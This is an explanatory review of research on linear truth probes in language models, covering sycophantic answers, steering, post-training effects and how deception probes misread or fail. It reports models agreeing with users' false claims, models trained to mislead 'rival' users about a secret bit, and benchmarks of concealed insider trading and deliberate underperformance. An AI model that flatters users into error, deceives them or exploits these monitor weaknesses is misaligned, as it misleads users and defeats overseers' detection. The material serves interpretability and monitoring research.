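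Ying and colleagues also tested plain-fact probes on earlier benchmarks in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies in a role-play. The probes transferred well to some of these, so their failure on sycophantic answers isn't simply a failure to handle anything more complex than a plain factual statement.

### What the score of 0.55 measures

The probe scored each reply as a whole, not the four options separately. It was never tested on whether A was correct while the model was answering D, so its near-chance result can't show that the model no longer represented the correct answer.

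In the geography teacher's conversation, the model's activations might still encode Canberra as the capital of Australia in the form that a plain-fact probe detects. But the probe might not detect the reply "Sydney" as false if the model represents going along with a user differently from asserting something false. The probe would then score at chance even though the activations still encoded the correct answer, just as it would if they no longer did.

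The probe trained on sycophantic answers provides some evidence against a complete loss. It separated the twins almost perfectly, although they differ only in the letter and its relation to the model's original answer. No letter consistently marks sycophancy across questions, so when the model gave the user's answer, its activations still carried some trace that the answer was not its own. That trace might only be a sign of conflict.

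### Is there a general truth direction?

Ying and colleagues take the success of the probe trained on everything as proof that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one kind of truth merely fails to find it. This is correct in a fairly weak sense, because such a direction can exist whether or not the model has any common representation of honesty. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), honest replies to a user at (0, 1), and sycophantic ones at (0, −1). A probe trained on plain facts learns the weights (1, 0) and can't separate the replies at all. The weights (1, 1) separate both sets perfectly, but they are just the sum of two unrelated directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

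Ying and colleagues also used a procedure that finds a direction separating true from false for all the kinds of truth at once, removes it from the activations, and looks for another at right angles to the last. The first direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also did well on every kind. After removing these shared directions, the researchers could still find ones that worked for a single kind of truth and fell to near chance on the others. When they erased one kind, such as empirical truth, probes for the other kinds still worked on their own material, but transferred less well to only some of the other kinds. They conclude that truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific, and a model they fitted to these results puts most of the weight on directions shared by three to six kinds. They also suggest that the fully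 general directions may be sums of specific ones, as in the example above.

A sum may be good enough for someone building a detector. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families and tested on models trained to pursue a goal and lie about it. The best probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe trained on answers about which country a city is in. Broad training data doesn't explain all of that gap, because simple linear probes trained on the same broad data reached between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer, and at the worst layer were no better than the earlier probe. Ying and colleagues also recommend training on diverse data, but warn that a new kind of deception could still go undetected.

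### Comparing directions

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 0 when the two directions are at right angles. Nearly all the truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B look unrelated by this measure. The cosine is close to zero for definitional and empirical truth, even though probes transfer almost perfectly between them, and also for sycophancy and definitional truth, where transfer is poor.

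The trouble is that the model's activations hardly vary in most of their 8,192 dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 matter for their data. Two probes can have very different weights in the others without this affecting how they classify anything. The team therefore used a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

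This formula is the Mahalanobis cosine, where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, so that every dimension varies equally and independently, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

Two probes can seem to point in nearly opposite directions and still rank almost all the data the same way. Suppose their weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which gives an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. If the data have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between them, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. The probes differ only in their weights on the second dimension, where the data barely vary.

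Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This undermines an argument in earlier work that a model must have several separate notions of truth because its probe directions are nearly at right angles.

The 0.98 is less surprising than it seems, however. The formula's numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the whole formula is the correlation between those scores. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and ranks it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must rank that domain well too. Calculating the correlation also requires labelled examples from the test domain to train that probe. Researchers can therefore use it to explain why a detector failed on sycophantic answers, but not to predict whether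 the detector will work on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about sycophancy by studying different components, in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and "truthful" directions from earlier research, and inferred that factual accuracy and resistance to a user depend on related but distinct mechanisms. There is still some overlap, since *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophancy and lying share attention heads.

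### Steering along the directions

To find out whether the model uses any of these directions, Ying and colleagues turned to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. Averaged over 14 directions specific to one kind of truth, the difference rose by 0.05, which multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93. It made both answers more probable, but raised the wrong one more. The sycophancy-specific direction did even worse than the general one.

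These effects were small. The specific directions added about 0.10 when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, but almost nothing when it favoured the wrong one, where they would have been most useful. The researchers say their interventions change the model's confidence but don't reliably reverse its answers.

The experiment shows that a direction that works for detection can be useless for improving factual recall, which is a good reason not to treat the combined probe as the model's own truth signal. The sycophancy direction's poor result isn't surprising, since none of these questions came from a user with an opinion and there was no sycophancy to correct. The experiment didn't test whether any of the directions could turn a sycophantic answer back into the original one.

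### What post-training changes

Ying and colleagues also compared several models before post-training (the base versions) and after it (the chat versions), this time leaving ethical statements out of the probes' training data. Probes trained on plain facts reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, they reached 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Leaving out the ethical statements may be why the 70B chat model scores 0.62 here and about 0.55 in the main experiment. The probe directions for plain truth and sycophancy were also more alike in the base versions.

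A plain-fact probe might fail on sycophantic replies because of their format, even with no user trying to influence the model. The plain facts are whole sentences, whereas a sycophantic reply says that the best answer is (D), and the content of D is back in the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that merely adding an instruction to judge correctness made the truth directions for simple factual tasks almost perpendicular to those found without it, and that transfer dropped sharply at some layers. Ying and colleagues could have checked for a format effect by filling in right and wrong letters with no user in the prompt, but they report no such control. Still, the probe's score of 0.74 in the base model shows that the format doesn't make transfer impossible. Format may explain why even that score is mediocre, but it seems less able to explain the drop after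 post-training.

The drop could have come about because post-training moved the representation of plain truth, the representation of sycophancy, or both. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, provide evidence that plain truth stays put. They took base, partly post-trained and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and found a truth direction in each from the difference between average activations on true and false statements. The directions were very similar. They then trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth, sometimes in a different version of the model:

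| Test statements | Probe from the chat model, tested on the chat model | Probe from the base model, tested on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe did about as well as the chat model's own, and its direction was about as effective at making the chat model call false statements true. But when Du and colleagues added the chat model's own refusal direction, the chat model refused every harmless request they tried, whereas with the base model's refusal direction it refused only 8%. So post-training can create or move a direction that governs how a model treats its user while leaving the one for plain facts nearly unchanged. If sycophancy behaves like refusal, the drop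 that Ying and colleagues found comes from a change in how the model represents giving way to a user, and its representation of the truth about cities and elements stays the same. No one has run both experiments on the same activations to confirm this.

The evidence for the drop is uneven. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, it appeared only when the researchers used stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small. A drop that depends on how the probe is fitted is hard to interpret as a change in the model.

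Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but this difference is disputed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's base models failed, and another study found that both larger size and instruction tuning increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says the evidence that training on human preferences strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational.

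*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested this training stage by stage, running three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of three open models. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. This doesn't refute Ying and colleagues, since fine-tuning is part of post-training, but it makes the preference stage an unlikely main cause. Ying and colleagues' comparison of first and last versions can't show at which stage the geometry changed. They also didn't test whether bringing the two representations closer together again would make a chat model less sycophantic.

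### Agreeing rightly and agreeing wrongly

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ask whether a model is in the same internal state when it repeats a user's false claim as when it repeats a true one. If so, a detector could at best identify that the model was agreeing. They call the first case sycophantic agreement and the second genuine agreement, and distinguish both from sycophantic praise, such as telling a mathematics professor that asking for 18 − 12 is brilliant.

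They counted a model as knowing an answer only if, when asked neutrally, it made the correct answer at least 2.7 times as probable as the best alternative and gave it in at least 80% of 50 samples. They then built dialogues from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. In each dialogue, the user says they believe either a wrong answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, or the correct one, and the reply agrees or disagrees, with or without praise. For each behaviour, they took the average activation at the reply's last token in examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average in examples without it.

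In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07, and in layers 20 to 30 the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same progression. A classifier detected disagreement almost perfectly in the early layers but labelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine, compared with 749 in the late layers. Praise had a separate direction throughout.

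This is compatible with the near-chance transfer in the work of Ying and colleagues. The replies in these dialogues came from templates, and the models almost never agreed with a false claim on their own. A sycophantic reply states that 18 − 12 is 5 and a genuine agreement states that it is 6, so an ordinary truth direction could tell them apart. The split in the middle layers may only show where the network has worked out the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Testing a plain-fact probe on their dialogues would show how much of the separation is due to truth alone.

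They also steered the models. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers. It changed no other behaviour by more than about 1 point. Subtracting the genuine-agreement direction reduced genuine agreement without changing sycophantic agreement. They conclude that the behaviours are causally separate.

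The starting rates weaken that conclusion. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so a single direction for agreeing with the user would produce the same pattern. Adding it would raise agreement only with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already at its maximum, and subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with true claims.

A test on TruthfulQA questions avoids most of this problem because both rates had room to rise. The model started out agreeing with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and correctly agreeing with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the sycophantic direction raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The directions therefore seem to differ in their effects, but only by a few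 points, which is less than in the arithmetic dialogues.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested a steering direction that did not distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. Users stated both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The direction was the difference between all agreements and all disagreements at layer 8. Steering with it cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed both sides, but also by 14% on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. The two kinds of agreement occupied different regions of the activation space, but the direction overlapped equally with both. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way up the network, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds still entangled in early layers. A later layer and a more selective direction might therefore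 do better, and Buchan does not claim otherwise.

### Facts and opinions

Most of Buchan's sycophantic topics were matters of taste, which have no correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models internally represent giving way on an opinion in the same way as giving way on a fact. In their conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects or resists it, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchange, and the model under study wrote the final reply. GPT-5 labelled each reply as giving way or not, and agreed with a human on 88 of 100 examples. For each model and type of sycophancy, Baez et al. kept 500 replies that gave way and 500 that did not.

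| Probe trained on → tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The AUROCs suggest that Gemma represents sycophancy on facts and on opinions in much the same way, while Llama does not. The steering results support this, as the directions for facts and opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the opinion direction could change the rate of giving way on opinions by 59 percentage points, while the fact direction could change it by only 19. Two separate directions also reduced Llama's sycophancy more than one combined direction, to 9% rather than 11% on facts and 7% rather than 14% on opinions. So the geometry that Ying and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen models may not hold for every model family.

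A control experiment limits what the probes can show. Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the replies instead of the activations. It scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, nearly as well as the probes, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. When a model gives way to the user, its reply tends to include an explicit concession ("You are absolutely right to challenge me!"), which a probe at the end of the reply can detect. Gemma's apparently unified representation of sycophancy could therefore partly reflect apologies that are worded the same way whatever the subject. The twins in Ying and colleagues' dataset are much less open to this objection, because the sycophantic and honest replies use the same sentence and differ only in the answer letter.

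## If a truth probe reads backwards, has the model lost the truth?

Probes trained on plain facts scored near chance on sycophantic answers, which is little evidence either way. Other truth probes read backwards, with AUROCs far below 0.5 on a model's false answers. To score near 0, a probe must detect something closely related to the truth, so a low score isn't enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. It is hard to work out what the probe is detecting.

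This is awkward to study with sycophantic answers because researchers can't choose when a model gives them. Several teams have therefore built models or prompts that produce false answers on demand.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a rule that produced systematic errors when it contained Bob. For addition, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. When the question was whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word like "not" or "never".

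The team trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method compared the activations for the two possible answers to each question, and recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

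These results come from fairly early in the network. In later layers, some probes trained on Alice's prompts followed the model's wrong output when applied to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of its best above-chance performance. The correct answer could still be recovered from Bob's prompts at the final layer, where a probe trained on them with correct answers scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

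A model needs some grasp of the real sum to recognise Bob's wrong one, whose first digit is one too high. It can follow his rule about "not" and "never" without knowing the right answer, yet in the harder test the best probe recovered 86% of the gap on those questions, compared with 81% on addition. This result makes the experiment more relevant to sycophancy, where a model can copy the user's answer without working out the right one. But fine-tuning had taught each model to answer the same kind of question correctly for Alice, often in an identical format, which may have encouraged it to compute the correct answer for Bob too.

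Mallen and colleagues also noticed that a probe trained only on Alice examples could be detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. The same ambiguity weakened the medical study by Joswin and colleagues.

### Probes that find an opinion

The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for probabilities that are consistent between a claim and its negation, has a more general version of this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Take the property of containing the word "Tuesday". Let the probe output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the word, and the reverse for questions without it. The two penalties are then

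[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0 and [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

Zero is the best score any probe can get, and probes for properties unrelated to truth can reach it too, so the formula does not favour truth. The property the method finds depends on what is prominent in the activations and on how training happens to go.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the added word. In a more realistic version, they introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then included her opinion of the review, which they chose at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model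 with instruction tuning, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

These probes may not have detected an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's view and again as the proposed answer, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the two words match. Either way, the activations still contained the review's sentiment, since a probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of their experiments.

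In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she got wrong because "she doesn't like capitalism". She never stated a view on the question being tested, but almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer for companies, while the rest gave the right one. All the probes used the same activations and differed only in their random starting weights.

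The unsupervised probes of Mallen and colleagues rarely matched Bob's answers, but they were trained only on Alice's prompts. When the team trained the Burns method on everyone's prompts, the share of the gap it recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. The method seems safest when the training data contain no competing opinion, but most conversations where one would want to use it do contain one.

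### A secret, an ally and a rival

Labels don't solve the problem if two properties have the same labels. Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* studies this in a game with a secret bit (0 or 1). The system prompt states the bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, which the prompt assigns to the two values. The letters change on every trial, so the reply "K" doesn't reveal the bit on its own.

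Some of the models learned the game by reinforcement learning. They gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for misleading a rival, and lost points for doing the opposite. Others had no such training and were instructed to lie to rivals.

Let t be the true bit and a the answer the game prescribes:

- for an ally, a = t
- for a rival, a = 1 − t

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ally trials to predict t. The labels for t and a are identical on those trials, so training the probe to predict a would produce exactly the same weights. The researcher could call the result a truth probe or an answer probe, and testing it on more ally trials wouldn't settle which it is, because the labels agree there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

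On rival trials the two descriptions come apart. Here are four invented ones:

| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

To evaluate the probe as a truth probe, we compare each trial whose true bit is 1 with each trial whose true bit is 0. The trial whose true bit is 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs (trial 1 against trial 4), so the AUROC is 0.25. When we evaluate the same scores as an answer probe, trials 3 and 4 become the positive examples. They score higher in the other three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

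The two always sum to one. If s₁ is the score of a random rival trial with true bit 1, and s₀ the score of one with true bit 0, then, leaving ties aside,

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(answer) = P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) = 1

A tie counts as half in each AUROC, so ties don't change the sum, which follows from the labels alone. A paper reporting that a truth probe's AUROC fell to 0.006 could use the same data to report that an answer probe transferred to new conditions with an AUROC of 0.994.

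With more than two options, the sum doesn't have to equal one, but a probe that follows a wrong answer will still do worse than guessing, as Joswin and colleagues' probes did.

### Training on both roles

The remedy is to train on trials where truth and answer differ. Jayabahu trained a second probe to predict the true bit on ally and rival trials together, then tested both probes on new rival trials, at the position from which the model predicts its reply. These are the AUROCs at the final layer:

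| Model | Rivals misled | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

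In the first Gemma model, which misled every rival, the probe trained on both roles ranked the trials perfectly from layer 4 to the last layer, 42. The ally-trained probe also worked in the earlier layers, but in one of the three runs its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27, and 0.000 from layer 29 onward. Mallen and colleagues had seen a milder form of this pattern, in which probes tracked the truth in the middle layers and the model's output in some of the late ones.

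The last two rows show that the reversal isn't inevitable. These models hadn't learned to deceive rivals. They gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time because the bit was 1 about half the time. Their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the truth, even though the training labels were as ambiguous as in the other rows. A probe trained on ambiguous labels may follow the answer, but we can't predict from the labels whether it will.

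The second probe can't be succeeding by taking a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. The true bit equals the answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, so the probe would have to reverse how it uses the answer depending on the role, which a weighted sum can't do. The second probe also isn't the first with its sign changed, because the two directions would then have a cosine of −1, and in four rewarded models the final-layer cosine was between 0.53 and 0.59.

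### Refitted and frozen probes

To find out whether a new prompt or further training has changed what a model represents, researchers may train a fresh probe for each condition and compare the scores. This has its own risk, because the probe changes along with the condition.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about what to tell rivals, and trained an ally probe on one reference wording. On rival trials with the other 14 wordings, that probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 without retraining. Ally probes newly trained on those wordings had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, but the frozen probe's results suggest that the low scores don't show the model had stopped representing the truth.

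The gap was largest under the strictest wording, which required the model to lie on every rival request. On the same trials, the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation could not show which to prefer. How often the model misled rivals did not explain the differences in fresh-probe scores across wordings. Under two of the wordings it misled them equally often, about 80% of the time, but the fresh probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

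*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a much larger set of 2,000 deception probes. The design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data.

Freezing a probe doesn't guarantee a better measurement. Jayabahu applied a probe trained on stated bits to a version of the game where the model had to work the bit out, and the probe's score fell as low as 0.282 in the rewarded Gemma model. Probes trained on the new version reached 1.000. Both results are worth reporting, including in studies of probes that flip partway through a dialogue, because a frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, while a newly trained one tests whether any direction does.

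### A bit the model has to work out

The system prompt contains the bit, so the probe may have scored perfectly by reading a copy of the prompt, just as a probe could find "Sydney" in the activations after a user typed it. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result.

The version with an inferred bit addresses part of the problem. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the model has to compare the two to get 0. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is hard to explain if the model is only copying the bit from the prompt.

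The probe might still have worked out the truth value itself from which queue is longer and which way the rule runs. But at layers 8 and 16, probes could read each of those facts perfectly, while the truth probe scored only 0.442 and 0.530. A weighted sum of the two facts can't give the truth value, because changing the rule reverses what the longer queue implies. The network had combined them by layer 24. From layer 28 onwards, a probe trained on two of the four question templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two.

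However, these models did not deceive reliably. In one run, Gemma misled rivals on 54.5% of trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73.3%. Jayabahu tried three times to train a model by reinforcement learning to tell allies an inferred bit and mislead rivals about it, but failed each time. So the perfect scores on a model that always lies come only from bits stated in the prompt.

### How far this carries over to sycophancy

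A model that always misleads a rival needs the correct answer to choose its own, since it has to give the opposite. Jayabahu's models therefore almost certainly contain information about the truth while they choose an answer. A sycophantic model may not, because it can just repeat the geography teacher's "Sydney". The rule about "not" and "never" in the experiment with Bob is closer to the teacher's case.

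The probe trained on both roles also had more training examples than the ally-trained one (700 versus about 350), and *The Truth Was Never Gone* includes no comparison with equal numbers. We can conclude that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The both-role probe's scores on held-out ally trials weren't kept, so the paper doesn't establish that one probe works for both kinds of user.

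The need for labelled rival trials is a bigger problem for practical monitoring. Training a probe on both roles helps a researcher explain why a monitor failed, but it doesn't provide a monitor for a model that nobody has caught yet.

The better truth probe, which was trained on both roles, identified a direction with less influence over the instructed Gemma model's answers. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the model's activations at layer 32, in varying amounts, on rival trials where the bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction trained on both roles. In the rewarded Gemma model, which never told rivals the truth, adding the direction trained on both roles produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000.

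This may be because the ally-trained direction lies closer to whatever selects the answer. But each push was the same on every trial, so it may have favoured the answer "1" regardless of the truth. Jayabahu also tried removing the second direction from the rewarded model's activations, and the model's behaviour didn't change. But a newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly afterwards, so the removal had failed. The unchanged behaviour therefore isn't evidence that the model ignores the bit.

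### The same reversal with "not"

Probes had read backwards before anyone trained a model to deceive. A probe trained on sentences like "Berlin is the capital of Germany" can fail on "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this with two directions in the model's activations. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the other also separates them but reverses when the statement is negated.

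*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes out how to find them. Subtract the average activation of false statements from that of true ones, once for affirmative statements (t_A) and once for negated ones (t_N). Then

general direction ∝ t_A + t_N

polarity direction ∝ t_A − t_N

Suppose affirmative statements lie at (1, 2) when true and (−1, −2) when false, and negated ones at (1, −2) when true and (−1, 2) when false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might learn the weights (1, 2). It correctly scores the true affirmative statement 5 and the false one −5, but it scores the true negated statement −3 and the false one 3. Subtracting the false point from the true one gives t_A = (2, 4) for affirmative statements and t_N = (2, −4) for negated ones. Their sum is (4, 0), and a probe along that direction classifies all four statements correctly.

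The probe in this example reads backwards because the second number is larger than the first. If the second number were 0.5 instead of 2, a probe trained only on affirmative statements would rank the negated ones correctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that the balance between the polarity direction and the general direction changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more.

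The reversal over "not" appears in early layers and then disappears, while the reversal over rivals appears in late layers and mostly stays. A plausible reason is that the early layers haven't yet combined the fact with the negation, and the late ones are already preparing an answer. A probe read at only one layer can't distinguish the two reversals from each other or from a real loss of the truth representation.

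Training on both kinds of statement worked fairly well. Bürger and colleagues report 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more complex ones, while Bürger's online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 94% and 95%. In a reply to a question there, Bürger said they couldn't rule out that the general direction is a combination of other features rather than a basic feature of the model. If it is a combination, another property that nobody has varied yet could reverse it again.

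### Correct answers and endorsed answers

In ordinary question answering, correctness also goes together with the model's own opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each maths or film question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct. Only fairly confident judgements counted, with a probability of "yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This gives four groups:

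| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Most answers a probe learns from are in A or D, where correctness and endorsement agree. A probe that tracks correctness should also rank the correct but unendorsed answers in B above the wrong but endorsed answers in C. Lu subtracted the average activation of all wrong answers from that of all correct ones, reading activations at the end of each answer, before the model received the question about its belief. In all eight transfers between maths and films, the resulting direction ranked C above B, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

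Lu then split the contrast between A and D into two parts, writing each letter for its group's average activation:

A − D = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] + ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The first part, s, is the effect of endorsement with correctness held fixed. The second, o, is the effect of correctness with endorsement held fixed. The endorsement direction transferred between maths and films with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441, so it read backwards every time. Directions built from shuffled labels, and random directions of similar length, didn't reproduce the pattern. The pattern also held after adjusting for answer length and the probability the model assigned to the answer.

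Lu's conclusion is narrower than the claim that the models represent what they endorse and have no usable representation of what is correct. The ranking can reverse even when such a representation remains. Subtracting the two parts gives C − B = s − o, so along the correctness direction the two groups differ by o · s − o · o. If the endorsement effect is large enough and overlaps with the correctness effect, this difference is positive and the ranking reverses. For example, if o = (1, 1) and s = (3, 0), then o · s is 3 and o · o is 2, so C ranks above B. But a probe with weights (0, 1) would separate correct from wrong answers perfectly in the same activations.

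Averages like Lu's can't make that adjustment, but a classifier trained on enough disagreements could. Lu did not test classifiers adapted to a task in this way. The sample was also deliberately limited to questions the models sometimes got wrong and judgements they made confidently, so we can't use it to estimate how often an ordinary correctness probe goes wrong in everyday use.

### Checks for a study of tailored answers

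In a conversation like the geography teacher's, a probe could follow the correct option, the user's option or the model's answer. A study needs conversations in which these differ. With two options, three kinds are enough, provided each also appears with A and B swapped:

| Conversation | Correct option | User's option | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right, model right | A | A | A |
| User wrong, model resists | A | B | A |
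| User wrong, model gives in | A | B | B |

Without the first kind, a probe can again succeed by ruling out the user's option. Without the third, it can succeed by following the model's answer. With all three, neither shortcut works, nor does any combination of the user's option and the model's answer. For example, both are B in the third row, where the truth is A, and in the first row with the letters swapped, where the truth is B. A non-linear probe could still get round this by detecting that the model is giving in and reversing its answer, which is a reason to start with linear probes. There should be equal numbers of each kind, and any probes being compared should have training sets of the same size.

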